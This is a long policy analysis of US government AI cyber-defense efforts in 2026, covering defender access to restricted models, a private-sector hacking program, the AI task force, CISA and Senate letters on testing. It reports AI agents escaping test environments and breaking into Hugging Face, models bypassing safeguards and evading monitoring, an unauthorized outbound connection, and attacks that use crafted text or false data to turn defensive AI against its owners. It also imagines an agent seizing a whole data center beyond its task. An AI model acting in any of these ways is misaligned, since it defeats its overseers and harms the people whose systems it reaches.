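| AI Cyber Defense Act | Federal government, $100 million | Nothing; a bill |
| Incubator and academy | Private investors would supply part of the money | Nothing; a draft order |

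### The case for wider access

Cory Ondrejka (2026) bases his argument in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* on the Hugging Face investigation. He is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit commercially from his recommendations. He argues that attackers use whatever works, including stolen accounts, leaked models and foreign software, while American defenders have to go through authorization, purchasing, compliance and audits. He says that when these requirements keep the best American tools from American defenders, the defenders respond more slowly and gain their experience on someone else's technology.

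Ondrejka wants qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors to get full-strength models. The provider would verify each person and log every action, with a fast way to add people during a major incident. He also wants the government to support American open models, since classified and disconnected networks can't connect to a commercial service. To find out whether this works, he would measure how long an authorized defender waits for the best available tool and how often models refuse approved defensive work. CISA waited nine weeks for access to Mythos, a poor result by the first measure.

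CSIS's proposed strategy for defenders also calls for trusted access, but as one of several things they need. According to the strategy, powerful models help when defenders can also decide quickly which flaws matter and then repair them. It calls on Congress to fund this work for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and on technology companies to release some of their defensive tools as open source. It also proposes that officials and AI companies agree on basic security requirements, which would apply six months later to any software that the government or its contractors buy.

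That last proposal could help a small utility more than access to Mythos would. A utility doesn't write the software that runs its pumps and usually can't change it, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to fix any flaw a model finds. Models that find flaws are most useful to the companies that make the software. If those companies have to meet a higher standard to sell to the government, their other customers will probably get safer products too. The utility itself mostly needs help with passwords, settings and detecting intruders, and much of that doesn't require a restricted model.

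### The risk of misuse

Ondrejka concedes the main objection to his proposal. Guardrails could not distinguish Hugging Face from its attacker because the same ability serves both. Checking identities does not remove the danger, because an intruder could steal a verified defender's login or an employee could misuse it. Stolen passwords played a large part in the attacks that officials described in 2026. If thousands of hospitals and utilities had accounts for an unrestricted model, each account would be worth stealing, and many would belong to organizations with weak security. A log would show what the thief had asked the model, but perhaps only after the attack.

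He replies that attackers already have these abilities, without supervision, through stolen accounts and open models. This is persuasive for the work Hugging Face needed. A freely available model could analyze the log, so the guardrails delayed a victim without denying attackers much. The argument is less persuasive for finding new flaws and writing exploits with the best models. CSIS noted that, by most assessments, China either already has models like Mythos or will develop them in slightly less than a year. If the second estimate is right, restricting these models still gives defenders some time. AI companies could therefore loosen their rules for analyzing attacks first and keep strict rules for creating new attacks.

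The tools can also cause harm without being stolen. According to CSIS, attackers have already used cleverly worded text to make defensive AI systems reveal confidential information and work against their owners. They have also fed such systems false data so that they respond wrongly. A defensive agent that can cut off accounts or change settings at a power company would be a valuable target for both methods. In September, Cairncross told chief executives to find out which agents run in their systems and what each one can access. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argued that the use of AI in US critical infrastructure was growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. A program that measures its success by the number of models deployed could make this worse.

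### Cost and staff

Free access to a model covers only a small part of what a utility has to spend. CSIS expects the upgrades needed to withstand AI-enabled attacks to be expensive, because many utilities run old computers and industrial control systems that need custom solutions. Cairncross said in September that replacing aging, unsupported systems was less "sexy" but important, and would require incentives. None of the pilots is known to pay for new equipment. CSIS also found that the best results from AI defenses still come from controlled tests and pilots, so adopting them would be a risk for a utility with little money.

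Staffing may be the harder problem. Nicole Tisdale, a former congressional and White House official, told a House subcommittee that more than 81 percent of community water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people. These roughly 40,000 systems have almost no technical staff. A model that reviews network data around the clock is of little use to them without someone to read its warnings and decide which to act on.

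Having another company run the model would be more practical for such a utility. OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their products, and the companies in the Texas pilot could work similarly. One provider with trained staff could then monitor hundreds of small systems, and only the provider would need an account for a restricted model. There would be fewer logins worth stealing, but a break-in at the provider could expose all its customers at once. CSIS sees a similar benefit in moving small organizations' data to large cloud services, which give those organizations the same protection as big companies.

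Providers charge for their work, and the administration has not announced who will pay once the Texas pilot finishes around the end of February 2027. A utility that couldn't afford these services in August 2026 probably won't be able to afford them after the pilot, unless the price has fallen or a government grant covers it.

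## Private companies in government cyber operations

The pilot projects in Texas and South Carolina help operators protect their own systems. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gives companies a more aggressive role. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a program in which private firms, under government control, break into foreign criminals' computers and may damage them. The memorandum also has a classified annex. The public text does not mention AI, but nothing in it prevents companies from using AI agents for this work.

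### Defense, disruption and retaliation

If criminals break into a hospital's network, copy its patient records and demand a ransom, the hospital can lock them out, cancel the stolen passwords and restore its machines from backups. These defensive measures are legal because the hospital owns the computers or has permission to use them.

Disruption means taking away something the criminals rely on, such as a website, an account or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Companies can legally do some of this. A cloud provider can close the criminals' accounts on its own service, and technology companies routinely help the Justice Department take down botnets, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Microsoft has a unit for this work, and Google recently set one up.

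Retaliation, often called hacking back, would mean the hospital breaking into the criminals' server to delete the stolen records or damage the machine. A company that does this on its own violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to intentionally damage one by sending it code. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that the law has long barred victims from hacking back. One practical reason for the ban is that the criminals may have hijacked the server from another victim.

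Whether a company's cyber operation is legal depends mostly on permission. Deleting malicious software from someone else's computer without authorization is illegal, even if it helps the owner. The industry's distinction between defense and offense is much vaguer. After a large security conference in March, Defense One (2026) reported that many federal contractors supported the administration's plans but were unsure where one ended and the other began.

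The act exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The new program, in which companies act on the government's behalf, depends on that exemption.

### Who approves an operation

The National Coordination Center runs the program. A January 2025 executive order, mainly about immigration, created the center to coordinate work against international criminal organizations. The White House described it as an "operational command center" for homeland security, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

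If the hospital wanted to act against the gang, it could sign an agreement with a security firm in the program and share what it knew. The firm would propose an operation to the center. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review each proposal. Each can approve operations for their own department after coordinating with the other. Before it acts, the firm needs written approval. It also needs a contract with one of the two departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million that the firm loses if it breaks the contract.

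The directors can approve two kinds of operation:

- A cyber surveillance operation secretly enters a system to collect information, including information for a later attack.
- A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. The definition extends to physical infrastructure that computers control.

They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The public text does not say whether a more senior official could approve one. If a firm finds that it has mistakenly hit an American's computer or a system in the United States, it must stop, limit the data it keeps, and tell the center, which informs the Justice Department.

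WilmerHale (2026), another law firm, pointed out that this is much narrower than a general right to hack back. It still goes further than Cairncross suggested soon after the March strategy. According to CyberScoop, he told an audience that he did not have offensive campaigns by companies in mind. He may have meant campaigns that companies run for themselves, which the program does not allow.

### Which groups are targets

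A target can be any foreign group that commits computer-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests, unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

The restriction covers only groups wholly under a government's direction, so a gang that a government pays for some jobs, or protects in exchange for favors, remains a permitted target. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) suggests that the administration may even want to hit such proxies. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* interprets the restriction more broadly, as a ban on going after state-associated groups.

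Many of the gangs that cause the most damage fall into this middle ground. According to CSIS, Russian criminal groups overlap extensively with state-sponsored hackers, and some of China's state-linked hackers also commit crimes for money. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes the line between criminal and state hackers in Russia as difficult to draw. Working out who controls a group can take months, by which time the criminals may have moved to other servers. The assumption that a group is independent saves that time, but it increases the chance that an American company attacks people whom a foreign government regards as its own.

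CSIS wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets, along with the intelligence behind it. The government would then decide who can be targeted, rather than firms that earn money from operations. Officials would have to update the list often, since criminal groups split up and change their names.

### Why the administration wants companies

The administration argues that American companies offer speed, scale and skills that the government has underused. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. It lists ransomware, fraud and sextortion among the crimes to be stopped, and attributes the problem to outdated rules, poor coordination and a lack of consequences for criminals.

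Those losses show that the problem is large, but not that more hacking would reduce it. The fact sheet doesn't estimate how many operations the government has forgone for lack of people, or how long past takedowns kept a gang out of business. CSIS makes a more specific case for using companies. It says some of them own huge parts of the internet's infrastructure and have intelligence on criminals comparable to a state's, while government hackers are busy with foreign adversaries.

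The program could also help organizations that can't defend themselves. If it shuts down a gang that would have attacked a small water utility with no technical staff, the utility benefits without installing anything. The benefit is smaller against the AI-assisted attacks that British and American agencies described in the fall. Those attackers used cheap, widely available software, so other criminals can easily replace a group that loses its servers.

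CSIS recommends starting with a pilot in which companies seize criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This seems sensible because officials could count the money recovered and the risk of physical harm would be low.

### Legal protection and payment

A participating company has to trust that the exemption for law enforcement covers it. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects private firms working for the government. Months before the memorandum, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported that new legislation might be needed. The memorandum cannot change the act, because only Congress can amend a statute.

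Even a favorable ruling would remove only some of a company's legal risk. Cooper and Chertoff found nothing in the memorandum on state computer-crime laws, the laws of the country where a target's server is located, or lawsuits by people whose systems a company damages. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but a recent Supreme Court decision, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, denies them that protection for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. A company that goes even slightly beyond its written approval is therefore in a much weaker position than one that stays within it.

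The government could promise to cover a company's losses only within limits. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises that might commit money Congress has not approved. They can cover some "unusually hazardous" risks, usually in work such as nuclear projects. The purchasing rules do not define the term, so it is unclear whether hacking a ransomware gang would count.

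CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year. Companies might well stay away without some protection, but blanket protection would cover even careless work. A $1 million bond is small next to the harm a mistake at a foreign hospital or power company could do. Protecting only actions within the written approval would give companies a stronger reason to be careful.

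Companies that take part also risk retaliation. Mexican cartels could be among the targets of the operations, and CSIS reports that companies have raised concerns about the safety of their staff. The law firm Steptoe warned that foreign adversaries working with criminals could respond by escalating their own attacks, which could also hit companies outside the program.

The memorandum also doesn't specify who pays for an operation. Companies probably can't work for free, because the federal Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services. Cooper and Chertoff expected later contract announcements to cover payment.

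### What AI agents could do in these operations

The memorandum's closest reference to AI is an instruction to the National Coordination Center to use "automation" to streamline the program where appropriate. This seems to concern the handling of proposals and does not clearly refer to the hacking.

In August, Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* argued that the administration would probably be open to companies using AI agents, including agents that work for long periods with little human input. It cited the Pentagon's agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, on using AI in classified systems, and signs that groups linked to China were already using agents for espionage. The main attractions of agents are speed and scale, which the administration also wants from companies, but none of this shows that it has decided to allow agents in the new program.

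The main concern in the article is loss of control. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were only working on a narrow test task, and OpenAI had tried to contain them. An agent in a government operation would have real targets and permission to break into them. It could attack the wrong systems, do more damage than planned, or interfere with another American operation. A foreign government might mistake the result for a deliberate American attack and respond, which in the worst case could lead to a military confrontation.

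In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to disable a gang's server, and the agent discovers that the gang rents space from a data center that also serves a foreign ministry. Taking control of the whole data center might be the quickest way to finish the task. A person would probably stop to ask, but an agent could go ahead before anyone at the company noticed.

Just Security proposed eight guardrails. Before an operation, companies would test their AI systems on realistic copies of computer networks, and senior officials would certify the systems as fit for use and notify Congress. During the operation, operators would monitor the agents in real time, be able to restrict or shut them down, and keep logs that nobody could alter. The government would allow AI operations against fewer targets than other operations, and only where the benefit clearly outweighed the risk. Companies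 that broke their contracts or acted recklessly while using AI would face heavier penalties, and the center would have to report to Congress when an AI operation exceeded its limits.

The incidents that Just Security cites happened in tests, and agents with better instructions and closer supervision might behave better. But permission to attack makes an agent harder to supervise in one respect. A monitor can treat any break-in outside a test environment as a failure, but during an operation it has to work out quickly whether the agent has chosen the right target.

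The memorandum's safeguards would help somewhat. A person has to approve each operation in writing, and the company has to stop when it discovers a mistake. But both rules were designed for plans that people carry out. An approved plan can't list every step an AI agent might choose, and stopping after a mistake is discovered does little good if the damage takes seconds. The public text also doesn't require anyone to report mistakes to Congress.

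Legal risk may still make companies cautious. Cooper and Chertoff point out that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight is, by definition, acting outside government supervision, so the company could be liable for what it does. A careful company might therefore use agents to study a target and prepare an operation, but have a person carry out the final step. Blanket immunity would weaken the incentive to be careful, so it would make more sense if it came with guardrails like Just Security's.

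### The Pentagon's cyber strategy

The military runs its own cyber operations, mainly under different laws, and the Pentagon's forthcoming cyber strategy is more explicit about AI. DiMolfetta, whose sources expected it in the second week of September, described it as the department's first since 2023. Katie Sutton, who leads cyber policy at the Pentagon, had said it would set a "clear and specific vision" for AI across the military's cyber forces. She also wanted to build cyber operations into ordinary military planning, so commanders could plan an attack on an enemy's communications alongside an airstrike.

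The Pentagon does not appear to have published the strategy by early December. On September 22, Sutton said that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She also warned of risks specific to AI, such as tampered data and weakened guardrails. Her remark about supply supports the argument that the government needs outside help, although she was talking about military operations and the August memorandum is about crime.

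The strategy and the company program could also interfere with each other. A company might disable a server that military hackers or an intelligence agency had been monitoring for months. The memorandum requires a procedure to prevent such conflicts across the Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments, federal law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that the first Trump administration abolished an earlier coordination process in 2018, reportedly to let commanders act more freely. Each check makes a conflict less likely but slows down a program promoted mainly for its speed. If the Pentagon expands its operations as Sutton wants, it will probably compete with the program for contractors.

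### Where the program stands

The program was still mostly unimplemented in September. In *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on September 9 that the FBI had a new strategy calling for more frequent operations against hackers, while the Justice Department was working on the rules for companies.

The two directors had until October 11 to agree on operating procedures, and no operation may go ahead without those procedures. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still trying to fill the program's leadership positions and had not settled payment or legal protection. It is not publicly known whether officials finished the procedures on time. By early December, no company was publicly known to have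 joined and no operation had been publicly reported, though the government might keep a successful one secret.

The directors owe their first status report by February 8, 2027, to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on November 23 in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run the national cyber director's office (ONCD) while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation as its director. CSIS had suggested that ONCD judge after a year whether to move oversight of the program to the director of national intelligence. If Davies has not been confirmed by then, Clayton could be judging whether his own intelligence office should oversee the program.

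## The White House AI task force, Congress and the role of CISA

The White House picked Jay Clayton, who already led its new AI task force, to run ONCD temporarily. Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In November the task force discussed how to get companies to report AI-powered attacks, and two senators asked it to lead a national effort on cyber defense. None of the task force's announced members comes from CISA.

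### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the task force in a social media post on Sunday, October 4, 2026, and called it the Super Intelligence Force. Five days earlier he had signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The group is supposed to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three members besides Clayton:

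- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is vice chair
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

The administration does not appear to have published an order or memorandum that sets up the group, defines its powers or gives it deadlines. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. Its members can still use the powers of their own offices. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue a company that misleads customers about security, and Kupor can speed up the hiring of specialists. But none of them can order a power company to report an attack, which would take a law or a regulator with authority over the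 company.

Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to critical infrastructure, had raised this problem in September, when Trump was talking about an "AI Force" without giving details. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026), they argued that a new organization would achieve little without clear goals, authority and accountability. They wanted officials to be able to limit or suspend development of a dangerous model until independent reviewers had seen enough evidence to let it continue, a power the task force is not known to have.

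An informal group can start work at once, and one that answers to the chief of staff may be able to settle disputes between agencies, like the one between Bessent and Cairncross in the spring. That would be useful because the June order divides its duties among the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and several others. But the Treasury, which is in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, is also missing from the announced membership.

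Clayton's temporary post at ONCD gives him a staff that already works on cyber policy with other agencies and with industry. It also puts one person in charge of the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the White House cyber office. Some companies may hesitate to describe their weaknesses to an official who also oversees the NSA's hackers.

As of early December, the task force does not appear to have published a plan, standard or report. The most detailed public account of its work covers a meeting on November 12.

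### Reporting attacks that use AI

At that meeting, members discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, an administration spokesperson told Reuters. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and the group looked for ways to let banks, energy firms, emergency services and other infrastructure providers disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both ideas were still under discussion.

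Better reporting would fill a gap, since neither the FBI nor CISA has said how many AI-assisted attacks there are. Reports could also protect other organizations. If a bank reported which setting an attacker had exploited, other banks could correct the same setting that day.

Constantin wrote that after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months after they happened. Independent researchers had found some of these incidents first.

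The administration does not appear to have published a form for these reports. A useful report would probably cover when the attack began, how the attacker got in, which systems and data the attacker reached, and what harm followed. It would also include traces that other organizations can search for, such as the internet address of the attacker's server or a copy of a malicious file, and any evidence that the attacker used AI. Cilluffo and Sellers wanted companies to preserve such evidence and to report serious AI incidents quickly to the authorities and the affected organizations. They also wanted AI providers to warn each other, so that an attacker who loses access to one service cannot continue unnoticed on another.

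Part of a system for collecting information about AI in cyber incidents may already exist. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write rules requiring many infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the same form could include a few extra questions about AI.

It is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. The victim's logs record the commands that reached its machines but rarely show who or what wrote them. Speed is a clue, though ordinary scripts are fast too. Unlike a simple script, which repeats the same steps, an AI agent can change its approach when something fails. If an intruder tries a stolen password, gets an error, finds a key in a settings file and logs in with it, all within a few seconds, that looks more like an agent than a person or a simple script. Investigators might also recognize traces of a known attack package such as ARTEX. But if the attacker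 used AI only beforehand, to find the flaw or write the exploit, the victim may see nothing unusual.

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the AI company may have better evidence, because its records could contain the attacker's requests. An investigator could match the times and commands in those records with the victim's logs, which is a good reason to collect reports from developers and victims together. This doesn't work when the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, as some of the criminals Britain's NCSC described have done.

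Banks have an additional problem because some AI agents that log in to accounts work for the customer, for example as budgeting tools, while others may enter the right password to commit theft. In some cases banks cannot tell customers' agents from rogue ones, according to a November letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

A rule that covered only AI-powered attacks would therefore be hard to follow. A water utility with no security staff would not know whether the rule applied to it, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could say it was not sure. It would make more sense to collect reports of all serious attacks and ask victims how confident they are that AI was involved, and why. Officials could then estimate what share of attacks involve AI, which they couldn't do from AI cases alone.

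### The information-sharing law

A hospital that reports an attack might have to reveal that it left a server unpatched for months. Patients could use the report in a lawsuit, a regulator could use it to impose a fine, and a journalist could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the report drew on advice from the hospital's lawyers, sharing it could waive the hospital's right to keep that advice confidential.

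The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers often call CISA 2015 but which is separate from the agency, reduces these risks. It exempts shared information from public-records requests, limits liability for sharing it, and protects the confidentiality of legal advice, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Hunton adds that the act limits how regulators may use the information and authorizes companies to monitor networks for threats and take defensive measures. Constantin explained that it also shields this monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. That shield matters for AI defense because tools that look for intruders may have to read large amounts of network traffic, including people's messages.

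The act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share in the way it prescribes. The address of an attacker's server would normally qualify, but a full account of how the hospital's managers ignored warnings might not. If the task force wants companies to be frank about their own mistakes, renewing the act may not be enough, and only Congress can change the law.

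Congress has struggled even to keep the act in force:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired after ten years |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After another gap of a few days, Trump signed a renewal through September 30 |
| September 2026 | The House approved an extension to December 11, as Alger reported |

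*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) described the House vote on the extension. The extension evidently took effect, because the act was still due to expire in December when the task force met. Congress does not appear to have renewed the act again by December 5. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal in 2025, but some members of Congress resisted, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

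If the act lapses, companies can still share information, but without the act's protections. Constantin wrote that "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds." A bank might then spend the first day of an attack deciding what it could safely tell other banks, while an AI agent tried the same method on them. Even short renewals do some harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) pointed out that companies struggle to make long-term plans for sharing information when they don't know whether they can rely on the law.

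In 2025, the White House also ordered the creation of a center for sharing information about AI security. In February 2026, Andersen, then a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the center and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Companies would have the same legal worries about sharing information with the center as with the government.

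### The dispute over CISA

The day after Trump announced the task force, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in the project. Four weeks later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security without the agency, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026).

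In May, when CISA was playing a small part in the response to Mythos, former officials gave more detailed reasons for involving it. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, said the agency needed to help develop the plan and should not "wait to be given marching orders." Michael Daniel, a cyber coordinator under President Obama, said CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but he told Axios it now lacked "the bench strength" to do so (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). An industry source said the cuts had also left companies less sure whom at CISA to tell about threats. This matters for the task force's plans, because companies can't report attacks quickly if they don't know where to send the report.

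More than a thousand people have left CISA, including key experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and by May nobody had replaced the chief AI officer who left last year. The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut as many as 766 more jobs. The agency has also reduced its help for infrastructure operators, as McKay (2026) reported in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*.

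A single anonymous source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. If that is accurate, it would explain why CISA has a small role and the White House gave prominent cyber duties to other agencies.

The administration has defended CISA's ability to do the work, though the agency has no announced seat on the task force. In June, Andersen insisted that CISA was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the AI security order. He had also told employees of plans to hire more than 300 people for critical jobs. If hiring stayed near that number, it would replace fewer than a third of those who left. In October the agency published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilds, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical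 infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee for CISA director, avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his Senate hearing on November 19, according to *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). LoSapio is the chief information security officer of Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to the government.

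Clayton's task force has chosen to work on reports from infrastructure operators, and CISA is the civilian agency that already handles such reports. Without CISA, the task force would probably have to build a second channel, and a utility under attack would have to work out which one to use. CISA already takes part in AI defense without a seat on the task force, by supporting the clearinghouse, scanning government code with Mythos and helping victims of attacks. A seat would not fix everything, since some experts doubted that CISA was protecting infrastructure effectively even before the cuts, Axios reported.

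### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

In August, before the task force existed, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a much larger role for CISA. It wanted the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. CISA manages eight of the 16 existing sectors.

The proposed sector would include frontier model developers, model parameters, evaluation systems, data centers, specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who made the proposal, argued that so many services now depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread through several sectors. For example, if hospitals, banks, and power companies used the same model to detect intruders, an attacker who disabled it would weaken them all at once. Data centers are also physical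 targets. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) cited Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centers.

Maksimov preferred CISA because of its legal mission and its experience with cross-sector problems. A designation would give AI companies access to federal services, often free, including help after an attack, security software and current threat intelligence. It would also affect which industries agencies help first when resources are short.

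Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thought the government would eventually treat at least frontier models as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. But he noted that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar requests, and he predicted a turf war over who would lead on AI security, in which the task force is now another participant.

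The proposed designation could draw CISA's help away from organizations that need it more, which is a greater concern after the agency's cuts. The leading AI companies can afford excellent security teams, while thousands of small water utilities have almost no technical staff. If an AI company and a utility called CISA on the same day, the designation could help the company get an answer first. That might be the right choice if the utility's own defenses ran on the company's model, but in most other cases it would be a poor use of a small staff. Intelligence about foreign spies would be more useful to the AI companies than free software, and would cost CISA less to provide.

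The administration does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Its March strategy already included data centers among the infrastructure to protect, which gives them some priority without creating a new sector.

### The October letter on testing and standards

On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles for regulating AI. They included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Six days later, she and Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

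The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands" of incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. Because the figure covers all of these behaviors, it can't be read as a count of break-ins. The senators asked for faster work on safety standards at NIST and for enough money and expertise at its testing center, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The center now appears as CAISSI, apparently CAISI renamed to follow Trump's preferred term.

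They also wanted the center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test advanced models independently, with help from universities and qualified private evaluators. The tests would cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and check whether a model tries to escape its test environment. The standards would apply to the environments where companies train and test models, so that an agent could not escape as easily as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

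AI companies and evaluators they choose currently do almost all of the testing for this kind of behavior, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Outside researchers can publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but confidentiality agreements restrict what else they may discuss. Painter also said that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring of AI agents because people can't keep up.

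The administration's voluntary testing focuses on hacking ability, so a model could score low on the benchmark and still ignore instructions. The senators' plan would catch more problems, but it needs many more testers and would increase the risk that someone steals an unreleased model.

Outsiders also can't tell who leads the government's testing, because the framework is secret. The June order gave the NSA the central role and CAISI none, but in October Johnson described CAISI as the administration's main testing body. The administration may have moved work back to the Commerce Department, or the two agencies may be running different tests.

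### The November letter on defensive AI

On November 17, Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again, asking the task force to lead a national effort on cyber defense. They noted that in October AI had found serious flaws, some decades old, in PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites. Governments and companies had shut down sites to install patches. The senators also cited breaches in Japan, the banks' trouble with unauthorized agents, and a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without permission. They acknowledged that the test did not show deliberate malice.

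They asked the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, NIST, CISA, other agencies and the national laboratories. The group would work on getting defensive AI to banks, hospitals, utilities, small businesses and government agencies. NIST would write guidance and evaluation methods for the tools, and CISA would speed up their adoption. The group would also work on securing the defensive AI agents themselves, with limits on what they can access, continuous monitoring, and outside audits.

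The senators also proposed a "grand challenge" to find and fix flaws in widely used software, based partly on Operation Patchlight, an idea from the think tank Institute for Progress. Participants would try to shorten the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and "effective protection," and NIST would independently measure the results. Protection could come before a permanent repair. For instance, when someone discovers a flaw in PHP, a website's owner can install a filter that blocks requests exploiting it, then keep the site online while testing the patch over the following days.

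The measure resembles the before-and-after figures that Moussouris wanted from the clearinghouse. The organizers could also measure how quickly participants detect and remove an intruder, to cover weak passwords and bad settings as well as software flaws.

Some of what the senators want already exists in a weaker form:

| Request | What was under way by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent testing by federal laboratories and outside evaluators | Voluntary government testing under a secret framework |
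| A meeting of developers, operators and agencies | Task force supposed to consult AI companies and infrastructure providers; CISA not an announced member |
| Defensive AI tools for hospitals, utilities and others | CISA's duties under the June order; pilot projects in two states |
| A national effort to find and fix flaws | Gold Eagle, which has published no results |
| Independent measurement of the time to protection | None publicly known |
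| A plan with responsibilities, milestones and resources | None published by the task force |

The last two requests would add the most. The administration has many separate projects, but the public can't see which agency is responsible for the overall result or whether defenders are getting faster. The senators asked for a plan that lists the funding and legal powers it needs, so the task force would also have to say what it can't do without Congress.

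Clayton had not commented on the letter by the next day, Greig and Smalley reported, and no later reply appears to be public. On the day of the letter, he attributed recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to organizations taking systems down to fix newly discovered flaws. Some of those systems were "not coming back as expected," he said on Fox Business, and some failed when handing work to other systems.

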